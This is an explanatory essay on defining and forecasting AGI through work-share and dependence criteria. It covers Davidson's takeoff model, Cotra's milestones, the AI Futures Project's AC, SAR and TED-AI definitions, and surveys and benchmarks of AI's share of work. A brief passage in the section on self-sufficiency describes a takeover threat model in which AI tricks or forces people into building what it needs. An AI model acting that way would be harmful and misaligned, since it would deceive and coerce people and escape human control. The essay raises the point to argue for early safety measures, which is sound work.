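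Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI. Epoch AI considers a range of estimates for remote and in-person work, with a pessimistic lower bound of 0.5 based on how poorly other goods replace food. A review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labour found mostly values from 1 to 3, and correcting for the tendency to publish low estimates suggested about 4. Epoch AI's own calculation from the shift to home working in 2020 gave 12.9, which it advises readers to treat with great caution.

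The estimated growth depends heavily on σ. Epoch AI modelled an economy in which AI multiplies the supply of remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs. In this model, the American economy roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of remote labour would add little more, because the economy would still need people for the in-person tasks.

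### Why the remaining tasks matter

A few tasks that AI cannot do can keep human pay high. Suppose that making one product takes 60 hours of task A and 40 hours of task B, and that neither task can replace the other. At a wage of $1 an hour, the product costs $100, so a person must work 100 hours to buy one. Once AI does A at 5% of the cost, the product costs $3 + $40 = $43, and 100 hours of work buys 2.3 of them. People now do only B, but B makes up 93% of the product's cost. Economists use the term "Baumol effect" for this shift of spending towards tasks that have not become cheaper.

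This result assumes that everyone who used to do A can do B, and that there is enough demand for B. If former translators cannot become nurses, nurses may gain while translators lose. The gain also disappears once AI can do B at 5% of the old cost too. The product then costs $5, and nobody will pay a person more than 5 cents an hour for either task. A hundred hours of work buys one product, as it did before AI, down from more than two when AI could do 60% of the work.

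Restrepo reaches a more general version of this conclusion. Once computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. People may still have jobs, but total output grows with computing power while wages stop growing, so labour's share of GDP approaches zero.

Restrepo also distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are likely bottlenecks. Crafts and fine dining are possible examples of accessory work, which people might keep doing forever without holding back growth. Two systems that can each do 99% of tasks may therefore have very different effects, even though a work-share criterion would rate them the same. People remain essential if the missing 1% is bottleneck work, but not if it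 is accessory work such as fine dining.

### Choosing a threshold

Common thresholds range from "most", usually meaning more than 50%, to 100%. Aguilera Briones reports that forecasters and risk researchers often use a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, counting roles AI could perform whether or not employers use it for them.

Davidson's model gives an idea of how much time the choice of threshold might add. It simulates the period between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Among simulations that reached full automation by 2100, the median period was 2.9 years. It was shorter than 0.8 years in a tenth of simulations and longer than 12.5 years in another tenth. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the same model, gives a median of 3.6 years. If progress is as fast as these medians,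 forecasts for the 50% and 90% thresholds should be close together, but in the slow simulations they could be many years apart.

These results depend heavily on Davidson's guess that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as automating 20% of tasks. Davidson thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible, and called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, could meet a 5% threshold, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

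World GDP was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to labour. Automating 20% of that labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, and automating 1% about $0.5 trillion. Since estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

Very high thresholds have a different weakness, because a forecast for 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few unusual ones, such as those that require a person to take legal responsibility or that rely on a personal relationship. If these make up 2% of remote jobs, AI may never reach 99%, however capable it becomes. A 90% threshold avoids most of this problem, but AI can meet it while people still do a critical tenth of the work.

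The wording can also make a threshold impossible to reach if it is read literally. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes a criterion that AI could meet by accounting for over 50% of total world wages, but employers pay wages only to people. Like Karnofsky's version, the criterion has to refer to what people earned for the same work in a base year.

### Which people, and at what cost

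Work-share criteria usually compare AI with the people who now do the work, which is a higher bar than the average adult. Davidson requires AI to do tasks as well as a human professional, while OpenAI's charter requires it to "outperform" humans. An AI lawyer that was only as good as a typical human lawyer would therefore meet Davidson's standard but not OpenAI's.

Cost limits vary even more. Restrepo sets none, so AGI exists once computers can do all work with some finite amount of computing power, even if this would be far too expensive in practice. In Restrepo's example, an AI therapist that devotes enormous resources to one patient might be better than any human therapist and still cost too much to use. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks researchers' forecasts, instead requires that most purely cognitive labour be automatable at better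 quality, speed and cost than people offer.

Davidson's limit lies between these. AI can "readily" do a task if employers would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they made them a priority. Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it, which requires both capable AI and enough computing power to run copies of it in place of everyone who does the task. For example, a single excellent AI radiologist that needs an entire data centre could perform radiology without automating it.

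Under a cost limit, whether AI meets the definition depends on local wages. Suppose AI can do an hour's worth of a bookkeeper's work for $10. That is within the limit in a country where bookkeepers earn $40 an hour, but not where they earn $5. A worldwide criterion must specify whose wages to use.

### The drop-in remote worker

Some researchers predict that AI will become a "drop-in remote worker", a term the Carnegie Endowment uses in discussing whether AI will replace workers. An employer could instruct and supervise such a system much as it would a human contractor, and have it do the whole job through a computer. This standard applies to whole jobs rather than individual tasks, because the system must handle everything the contractor would, including unclear requests and changes of plan.

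"Drop-in" is stricter than Davidson's "readily" in one respect, because a drop-in worker should fit into the work as it already is, while Davidson allows an employer up to a year to reorganise work around the AI. A system could therefore automate most of the work in an office that had rebuilt its procedures for AI and still fail as a drop-in worker in an office that had not.

The term also needs a base year, because AI changes which jobs are advertised. By late 2025, AI agents could probably have done many of the small jobs that clients posted on freelance websites in 2022. But clients had begun to try a chatbot before hiring anyone, so the easy jobs were disappearing from the websites. A definition such as "could do half of the remote jobs advertised in 2022" keeps the set of jobs fixed, although somebody has to keep a record of those jobs and of what counted as good work.

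### Could do or does

Most of these criteria concern what AI could do. Criteria based on what it actually does can be met years later. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and psychiatry, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

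If the two forecasts are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the gap then lasts less than three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Healthy employment in 2028 would therefore not refute the forecast that AGI might arrive by 2027. The gap understates the effect of changing "could" to "does", because Alexander also lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%.

Alexander bases the ten-year median partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and on signs that AI is spreading faster. Regulation could lengthen the gap, but AI could shorten it by helping with its own adoption, such as by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Davidson similarly expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic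 tasks to over 95%, assuming that it does what people intend.

Others expect a longer delay. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will spread slowly because people must first develop useful products, train workers, reorganise companies and change laws.

### What dated forecasts show

Explicit forecasts of this kind are fairly rare, and most use slightly different wordings. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, three forecasters answered the same question of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI 40 years. The table converts these answers into calendar years and includes a later forecast by Erdil, from *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025).

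| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What AI could do | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in *AI Timelines* | 2023 | 99% of jobs fully remote in 2023 | 2027 |
| Cotra, in *AI Timelines* | 2023 | 99% of jobs fully remote in 2023 | 2036 |
| Erdil, in *AI Timelines* | 2023 | 99% of jobs fully remote in 2023 | 2063 |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 2023 | 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 value | 2043 |
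| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |
| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question in 2023, so the 36 years between their forecasts reflect different expectations of AI, not different definitions. By 2025, Erdil's median had moved about 18 years earlier. The change in wording from 99% of remote work to "all" of it cannot explain this shift, since "all" is a slightly higher bar. By contrast, the ten-year gap between Alexander's medians for AI that could do the work and AI that does it comes entirely from the change of criterion, because Alexander made both estimates with the same beliefs about AI.

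Davidson's date depends on the model as well as the definition. An earlier model lacked several of Davidson's additions, such as AI speeding up its own development. With the same assumptions about how much computing power AGI would need, it gave a median of 2053, ten years later than Davidson's. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports 2045.

FutureSearch's chart of forecasts obscures such differences by putting 15 forecasts from individuals and groups on one scale, under the heading of "most" purely cognitive labour. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The chart is more reliable for tracking how each forecaster's view changed than for comparing forecasters. All those who updated their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

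### Capability and market conditions

Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's abilities, as when a ticket machine replaces a clerk. AI could also match people at unpaid tasks, such as looking after one's own children, which is hard and valuable but excluded from measures of paid work. A work-share criterion therefore depends on labour market conditions as well as on what AI can do.

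The objection applies most strongly to criteria with a cost limit. If a government raises the minimum wage, AI may immediately become cheaper than people at more jobs, and the share of work could cross the threshold without any change in AI. A chip shortage could bring the share back below it.

Defenders of these definitions argue that people care about AGI largely because of its effect on work, so a criterion should measure that effect. Such a criterion is more useful to a labour ministry than to someone worried about dangerous abilities. A government or company might pay a hundred times a scientist's salary for an AI system that could design a new weapon, so a criterion with a cost limit could miss the danger.

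A forecaster can separate capability from cost by publishing two figures for the same base-year basket of tasks: the share AI could do at any price, and the share it could do for less than people were paid to do them. If a price cut raises only the second figure, AI has become cheaper but not more capable.

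## Defining AGI by what would be lost without AI or without people

Dependence criteria use a removal test, in which we imagine taking away AI or people and estimate what would be lost. This can give a different result from work-share criteria, which measure how much of the work AI does. An office that gives AI half of its tasks might be able to take them back a week later with little trouble, while one that gives AI a tenth of its tasks might find that nobody can work without it. The first office ranks higher on work share, although the second depends more on AI.

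The test has three forms. We can remove the AI and see how far output falls. We can compare that with how far it falls if we remove the people instead. Or we can remove the people and see whether the AI continues to operate.

### Removing the AI

The simplest criterion of this kind is the share of jobs that nobody could do without AI, or the share of output that would be lost without it. Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as "intelligence too valuable to shut off", which is close to this idea. Definitions that name a percentage, such as "half of all jobs depend on AI", are hard to find, and so are forecasts of when AI will reach such a threshold.

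The loss is easy to calculate if we know the uplift, *u*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a worker or team. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit an hour without AI and *u* units with it. If the AI disappears and the worker falls back to the old speed, output drops from *u* to 1. As a share of current output:

loss = (*u* − 1) ÷ *u* = 1 − 1/*u*

| Uplift | Output left without AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|
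| 1.2 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |

The loss equals the share of working time that AI saves. A worker who finishes the same work in 17% less time with AI has an uplift of 1.2 and would lose 17% of output without it. The loss is smaller than the gain from adding AI. At an uplift of 2, for example, adding AI raises output by 100%, while removing it cuts output by 50%. High thresholds are further apart than they look, since a 90% loss requires an uplift of 10 and a 99% loss requires an uplift of 100.

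The loss for a whole economy is the average of the losses for each group of workers, weighted by current output. If half of output comes from workers with an uplift of 4 and half from workers who don't use AI, the total loss is half of 75%, or 37.5%. Putting the average uplift of 2.5 into the formula would give 60%, overstating the loss. The weighted average of losses is itself too low if the second group cannot work without what the first group makes.

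The share of jobs that depend on AI can be very different from the share of output that does. If AI doubles every worker's output, removing it halves total output, but everyone can still do their job. A criterion based on jobs therefore needs a rule for when a job counts as impossible without AI, such as when the worker's output would fall by more than 90%.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar criterion in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that is met under two conditions. First, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that the speed-up comes from AI doing research and not from other causes, such as more computing power. If progress would return to its old rate without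 AI, this doubling is an uplift of 2 and a loss of 50%.

A past rate of progress is easier to observe than the rate there would be today without AI, but the two may differ. If AI research has become harder since then, progress without AI would now be slower than the old rate, and removing AI would reduce progress by more than 50%.

The formula also requires the uplift in the output the criterion is about. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff, so making the staff twice as fast does not double the rate of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which means that progress would be about 41% slower without AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

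### The electricity objection

Most jobs would stop without electricity, so it meets almost any threshold for the share of jobs that depend on a technology, even though it is not intelligent. Because AI runs on electricity, cutting the power would also remove the AI. The loss without electricity is therefore always at least as large as the loss without AI, so electricity would always rank at least as high as the best AI system by this criterion.

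*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar example from farming. If farmers gave up all their machines and worked like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, which corresponds to a more than tenfold uplift. But if people stopped doing farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive.

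A higher threshold does not solve the problem. If total output is the number of workers multiplied by *u*, it is zero without workers, however large *u* is. At an uplift of 1,000, removing the AI would cut output by 99.9%, so an economy could depend almost completely on AI that produces nothing without people. Counting only office work does not help either, because most of that would stop without electricity too.

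Todd distinguishes a tool that makes people more productive from an AI that can act as an independent agent, which is more like adding workers. In Todd's account, electricity, computers and the internet kept GDP growing at a steady 2% a year, but true AGI could speed up growth.

Estimating the loss from removing AI is still useful for contingency planning. A hospital that would lose 75% of its capacity if its AI supplier had an outage needs a backup, whether or not the AI is generally intelligent.

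### Comparing two removals

Todd's version of the test solves the electricity problem by comparing the loss from giving up the AI with the loss from dismissing the researchers. A tool can never pass, because dismissing the people who use it would lose all the output, and giving up the tool can't lose more than that. To pass, AI must be able to produce more without people than people can produce without AI.

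Cotra calls this point "parity" and places it between two other milestones. "Adequacy" comes first, when machines can produce only a little in a sector without people. "Supremacy" comes last, when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best agree with the computer's moves. The made-up numbers below show how the milestones relate to the two losses. Current output, with both people and machines, is 100 in every row.

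| Case | Output without the machines | Output without the people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | 8 | 0 | None |
| AI assistant with an uplift of 4 | 25 | 0 | None |
| AI that barely manages alone | 25 | 2 | Adequacy |
| AI that does better alone than people do alone | 25 | 40 | Parity |
| AI that people only slow down | 5 | 105 | Supremacy |

A sector at parity can still need people. In the fourth row, dismissing everyone would still reduce output by 60%. Cotra points out that people could be much better than AI at several important tasks when a sector first reaches parity. Whether AI can replace the staff therefore depends on the size of the loss without people, not just on which loss is larger.

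Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research only by what would be lost without people. The milestone is reached when the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and describes the milestone as somewhat beyond parity.

AI could meet the definition before reaching parity, however, if computing power is the main limit on research. Suppose that people alone could keep up 90% of the current pace and AI alone 80%. Dismissing the staff would slow research by only 20%, which meets the definition. But giving up the AI would slow it by only 10%, so AI would not have reached parity.

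In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She also warned that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

Adequacy is especially hard to observe. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, notes that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Cotra thought that AI agents working alone in early 2026 would probably get stuck within weeks.

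### The exact definitions of AC, SAR and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses comparisons of this kind to define milestones and forecasts when they will be reached. The best known is the Automated Coder (AC), its milestone for parity in coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

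The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has a higher bar. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That human team would be much stronger than the company's actual staff.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or surpasses the best human experts in "virtually all cognitive tasks". It belongs to the same series of milestones, but its definition combines an ability criterion with a work-share criterion and does not involve removing AI or people.

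The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, makes each definition more exact by hypothetically bringing the AI into the present day and limiting how much computing power it may use.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Match the productivity of a project's human coders working without AI | 5% of the project's supply |
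| SAR | Match the research taste of the project's human researchers if all were as skilled as its best one, and also qualify as an AC | 1% of the company's supply for the SAR, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Half of the country's AI computing power for any 10% of those jobs |

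"Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. SAR gets a smaller budget than AC because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. Without these budgets, a system could meet either definition by using more computing power than any company could afford.

The definition of TED-AI allows a system to use up to half of the country's AI computing power for every 10% of remote jobs it automates. At that limit, automating all 95% at once would take almost five times the national supply, so a system that only just qualifies could do about a fifth of American remote jobs at any one time. TED-AI could arrive years before there was enough computing power to replace most office workers.

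A reader of the forecasts objected that "virtually all" makes the definition of TED-AI useless, because 99% can be much harder to reach than 98%. The model's 95% figure partly addresses this, but it applies to remote jobs, while the short definition applies to cognitive tasks and requires top-expert performance. Ordinary professionals do most remote jobs, so AI might be able to automate 95% of those jobs without matching the top experts in each field.

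The definition of SAR has also changed. Earlier work by the AI Futures Project required the AI to match the project's best researchers if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The 2025 definition dropped both multipliers, so a forecaster could move the date for SAR earlier without expecting faster progress. Dates under the current definitions are very close. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

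### A choice that no company faces

The definition of AC depends on a choice that companies do not have to make. One reader pointed out, in the discussion of the forecasts on the AI Futures Project blog, that a company would suffer badly and fall behind its rivals whichever option it chose. Forecasters who disagree about whether AC has arrived cannot settle the matter by watching what the company does. The choice becomes easy only well after AC, when the engineers contribute so little that the company would dismiss them anyway. The project conceded these weaknesses in a reply but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

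Another reader suggested waiting until a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll, because labour laws make layoffs a poor measure. An accountant could check this, but the electricity objection would apply again. A factory may spend more on electricity than on wages, although electricity cannot run the factory. Spending can also fall when AI gets cheaper, even if the company depends on it more.

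The stated preference and the computer model can also give different results. A company might keep its engineers because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, even though the AI would produce more without them. The model is a better guide to what AI can do because it compares productivity directly, but somebody still has to estimate what AI and people would each produce alone.

### Removing the people

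Coinlive reports that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in a post that AGI is AI that could keep civilization going by itself if all humans suddenly vanished and the AI were put into robot bodies. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, another report of the same post, Buterin admitted that this would be very hard to measure. But he thought it captured the difference people sense between AGI and today's AI, which is a tool that constantly needs human input.

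Cotra proposed a similar milestone in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, partly because she finds "AGI" too vague and tries to avoid the term. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits if every human suddenly died.

The AI would have to do several kinds of work:

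- **Maintenance.** Robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the data centres and one another.
- **Growth.** More efficient software might make room for extra copies at first. Later the AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build new data centres and power plants.
- **Adaptation.** It would have to find new materials when old sources ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

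The last of these would eventually require science well beyond what people know today. Cotra expects that the AI would build more capable successors, but she does not require it to.

Electricity and tractors fail this test. An AI that could do every office job would also fail if people still had to repair the power lines. Self-sufficiency is therefore a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI, and a different kind, because it includes physical work. Something can also survive and reproduce without general intelligence, as grass does. Buterin's requirement to continue civilization excludes such cases more clearly than Cotra's requirement to make copies.

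Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself. But AI could take control earlier, while it still relied on people for physical work, and trick or force them into building what it needed. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safety measures.

### Why Cotra counts actual deployment

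Buterin's definition assumes that the AI already has robot bodies, while Cotra's requires the robots and factories to exist and the AI to be running them. If companies had AI that could build and maintain power plants but still used people for this work, the AI might not have enough robots when the people died, and so might fail Cotra's test even though it would pass Buterin's.

Cotra considers this "a feature rather than a bug" for forecasting, though it looks like a flaw in a measure of what AI can do. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do all the work, because production would become faster and cheaper. In her view, regulation, company culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this by at most a couple of years. The AI industry is not heavily regulated, it adopts new technology quickly, and AI companies could take over parts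 of the supply chain that were slow to automate. Someone who expects a delay of decades disagrees with her about the future of AI, and a good forecasting question should reveal that disagreement.

Outsiders can also verify deployment more easily than an unused ability, because they can count robots and visit mines. The drawback is that the date depends on two uncertain events, AI learning the skills and robots becoming widespread. Two forecasters might both answer 2040, one because they expect AI to learn the skills late and the other because they expect robots to spread slowly. Asking them for a second date, for when AI could do all the work if it had enough robots, would reveal this difference.

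### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably survive and grow for centuries.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a later forecast than hers, with a median of 50 years, less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Both use her definition, so the gap of about 40 years reflects different expectations about AI and robots.

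Part of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee thinks current humanoid robots lack the touch and fine control of human hands, break down too often and cost too much to repair. Once a prototype has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and she says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year.

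The timing of these forecasts depends heavily on how many robots AI would need. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, a rate Cotra raises as a hypothetical. They will have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 14 and a billion after 17, even if none wear out. Cotra says AI would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year forecast is compatible with yearly doubling if today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend. If AI needs as many robots as Lee says, production must grow faster to meet that forecast.

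Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The profit argument is weaker for obscure parts of the supply chain, where automation would earn less, and for those she relies on general-purpose robots.

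Cotra also suggests a more gradual measure, the number of people that the AI population still needs. She guesses that this number is in the tens of millions today. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, AI could get by with a small group of people who helped willingly or under threat. Tracking the number would give warning long before it reached zero. It would also help during a period she expects, when AI does most of the work but nobody is sure whether it could manage without the remaining people.

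### Time to adjust, and jobs that AI created

The result of a removal test depends on how long after the removal we measure. Ten translators with an uplift of 4 might together produce 40 pages an hour with AI and 10 at their old speed. If they are out of practice and produce only 8 pages an hour on the first day without AI, the loss is 80%, not the 75% the formula gives. If, a year later, they have regained their old speed and their employer has hired ten more translators, output is 20 pages an hour and the loss is 50%, although the wage bill has doubled.

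Jobs that exist only because of AI create another problem. Suppose that 100 people each produced 1 unit of work before AI. Now 80 of them do the same work with an uplift of 2 and produce 160 units. The other 20 have new jobs, such as testing AI systems for faults, and their work is worth another 40 units. If the AI disappears, we can measure the loss in three ways:

- **All current work.** Output falls from 200 units to 80, a loss of 60%.
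- **Only the kinds of work that existed before AI.** Output falls from 160 units to 80, a loss of 50%.
- **The same work, after the 20 people return to their old jobs.** Output falls from 160 units to 100, a loss of 37.5%.

Counting jobs that AI has created makes an economy look more dependent on AI. A base-year basket of tasks avoids this because it includes only tasks that people were paid to do before those jobs existed.

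The test must also specify which AI systems to remove. Losing only the newest model would hurt a software company much less than losing every AI system, because its engineers could go back to last year's version. Removing all AI might mean removing spam filters and search engines, which people used long before AGI seemed close.

The result of removing the people also depends on how long they are gone. A data centre might run for weeks without anyone to maintain it, and a large store of spare parts might keep it going for years. Cotra's word "indefinitely" excludes both cases. For AI research, she thought it possible that tens of thousands of agents producing very bad code would make a little progress over several years. The same agents could therefore pass a test of adequacy that lasts a decade even if they would fail one that lasts a month.

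## Measuring the share of work AI does today

Forecasters who use a work-share criterion need a measurement to go with it. In 2026 the available figures run from zero to well over half, even for similar kinds of office work, mostly because they measure different things. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- **Work AI could do.** AI would produce an acceptable result if someone gave it the task.
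- **Work in which people used AI.** This includes a quick question, and a draft that the worker threw away.
- **Work AI finished.** Somebody used the AI's output without having to repair it.

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week. AI's share of the job is 40% if we count the tasks AI could do (16 hours' worth), 30% if we count the time the analyst spends using AI (12 hours), and 7.5% if we count the work AI finishes with no need for correction (3 hours' worth). The 12 hours of use may not all go to tasks AI could do, because the analyst may use AI for tasks it does badly. The analyst may also never try AI on some tasks it would do well.

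### Asking workers and firms

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey working-age Americans about generative AI. They ask how many days in the past week people used it for work and roughly how long they used it on those days, then calculate the share of all work hours spent using it. That share rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025.

This is a good measure of how much time people spend with AI, but a poor one of how much work AI does. If an AI agent needs ten minutes of instructions to do a task that used to take five hours, the worker will report ten minutes. Better AI could therefore lower the figure, much as cheaper AI can lower AI's share of spending.

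A newer survey, Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, comes closer to measuring what people hand over. In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about common office tasks. The share of workers who delegate differs from the share of work they delegate. If one worker in five handed over a tenth of the job, AI would be doing 2% of the work. Epoch AI also warns that replacing people at particular tasks does not necessarily mean replacing them in their jobs.

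Government statisticians mostly measure AI use by asking employers. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) reviews the American data collections relevant to AI at work. The main regular source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and surveys part of it every two weeks. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%, mostly because of the change in wording.

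Counting firms also gives a very different result from counting workers. In an economy with one company of 10,000 people and 99 companies of 10 people each, if only the large one uses AI, 1% of firms use it but 91% of workers have an employer that does. Neither figure measures how much of the work involves AI, since a firm can answer yes even if only one employee uses it to draft advertisements.

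Surveys of workers and surveys of firms both miss some AI use. Workers may hide it from an employer who forbids it, or fail to notice AI inside ordinary office software, and the manager who answers for a firm may not know how its staff use AI. Vague questions can also make estimates too high, if people count older software as AI.

### Sorting conversations by task

AI companies can directly observe how people use their models. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with its Claude models and uses software to match each one to a task in O*NET, the US occupational database. In the first report, from February 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By January 2026, with several samples pooled, the figure was 49%.

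In this measure, a task counts once it appears often enough in the conversations, even if most people in the occupation still always do it without AI. Some of the users may not work in the occupation at all. For example, a tenant who asks about a lease is doing a task that the database lists under lawyers. The finding therefore doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs.

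The logs also come from one company, so they omit work done with other companies' models. Programmers use Claude heavily, so programming makes up a much larger share of the conversations than of the American economy. Epoch AI has built a similar resource for ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, which draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Combining several companies' logs would reduce the bias, but conversation logs don't show what the user did with the answer afterwards, such as sending it straight to a client, spending an hour fixing it or deleting it.

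### Grading samples of work

Researchers test what AI could do by giving it work tasks and having people judge the results. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. It has 1,320 tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Experts compare a model's output with a human's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the humans in the first results. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched them.

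Parity on such a test does not mean that a model's work can be used without review. A model that wins half of the comparisons may lose the other half, and an employer has to find out which outputs are bad. Experts may also prefer one report to another without being willing to send either to a client.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses a stricter standard. AI agents attempt whole projects of the kind clients post on freelance websites, and succeed only if a client would accept the result (*AI Still Can't Do Most Real Jobs*, 2026). A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives early figures for 240 projects in 23 fields. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. About 46% of the failed projects were below professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or delivered in unusable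 files.

These models are now well over a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to AI in late 2026. But Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched experts on GDPval at about the time of these results, so a forecaster in autumn 2025 could have put AI's share of professional work near half or near zero, depending on which test they used.

Test designers disagree about which work to sample. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a benchmark of 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, on which the best model scored 12% in early November 2026. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from the few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, property and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating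 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by late November the benchmark had 206 tasks and a new leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. Choosing tasks this way makes sense for tracking the best models, but it cannot measure the share of work AI does, because a work-share criterion covers all the work in some category and GDPx samples only the most valuable parts.

### Scoring AI on thousands of tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), uses the broadest sample so far. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in the O*NET list for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They took 6,648 of these tasks and wrote up to two concrete examples of each, 12,078 in all. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated every answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, which produced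 over 60,000 ratings.

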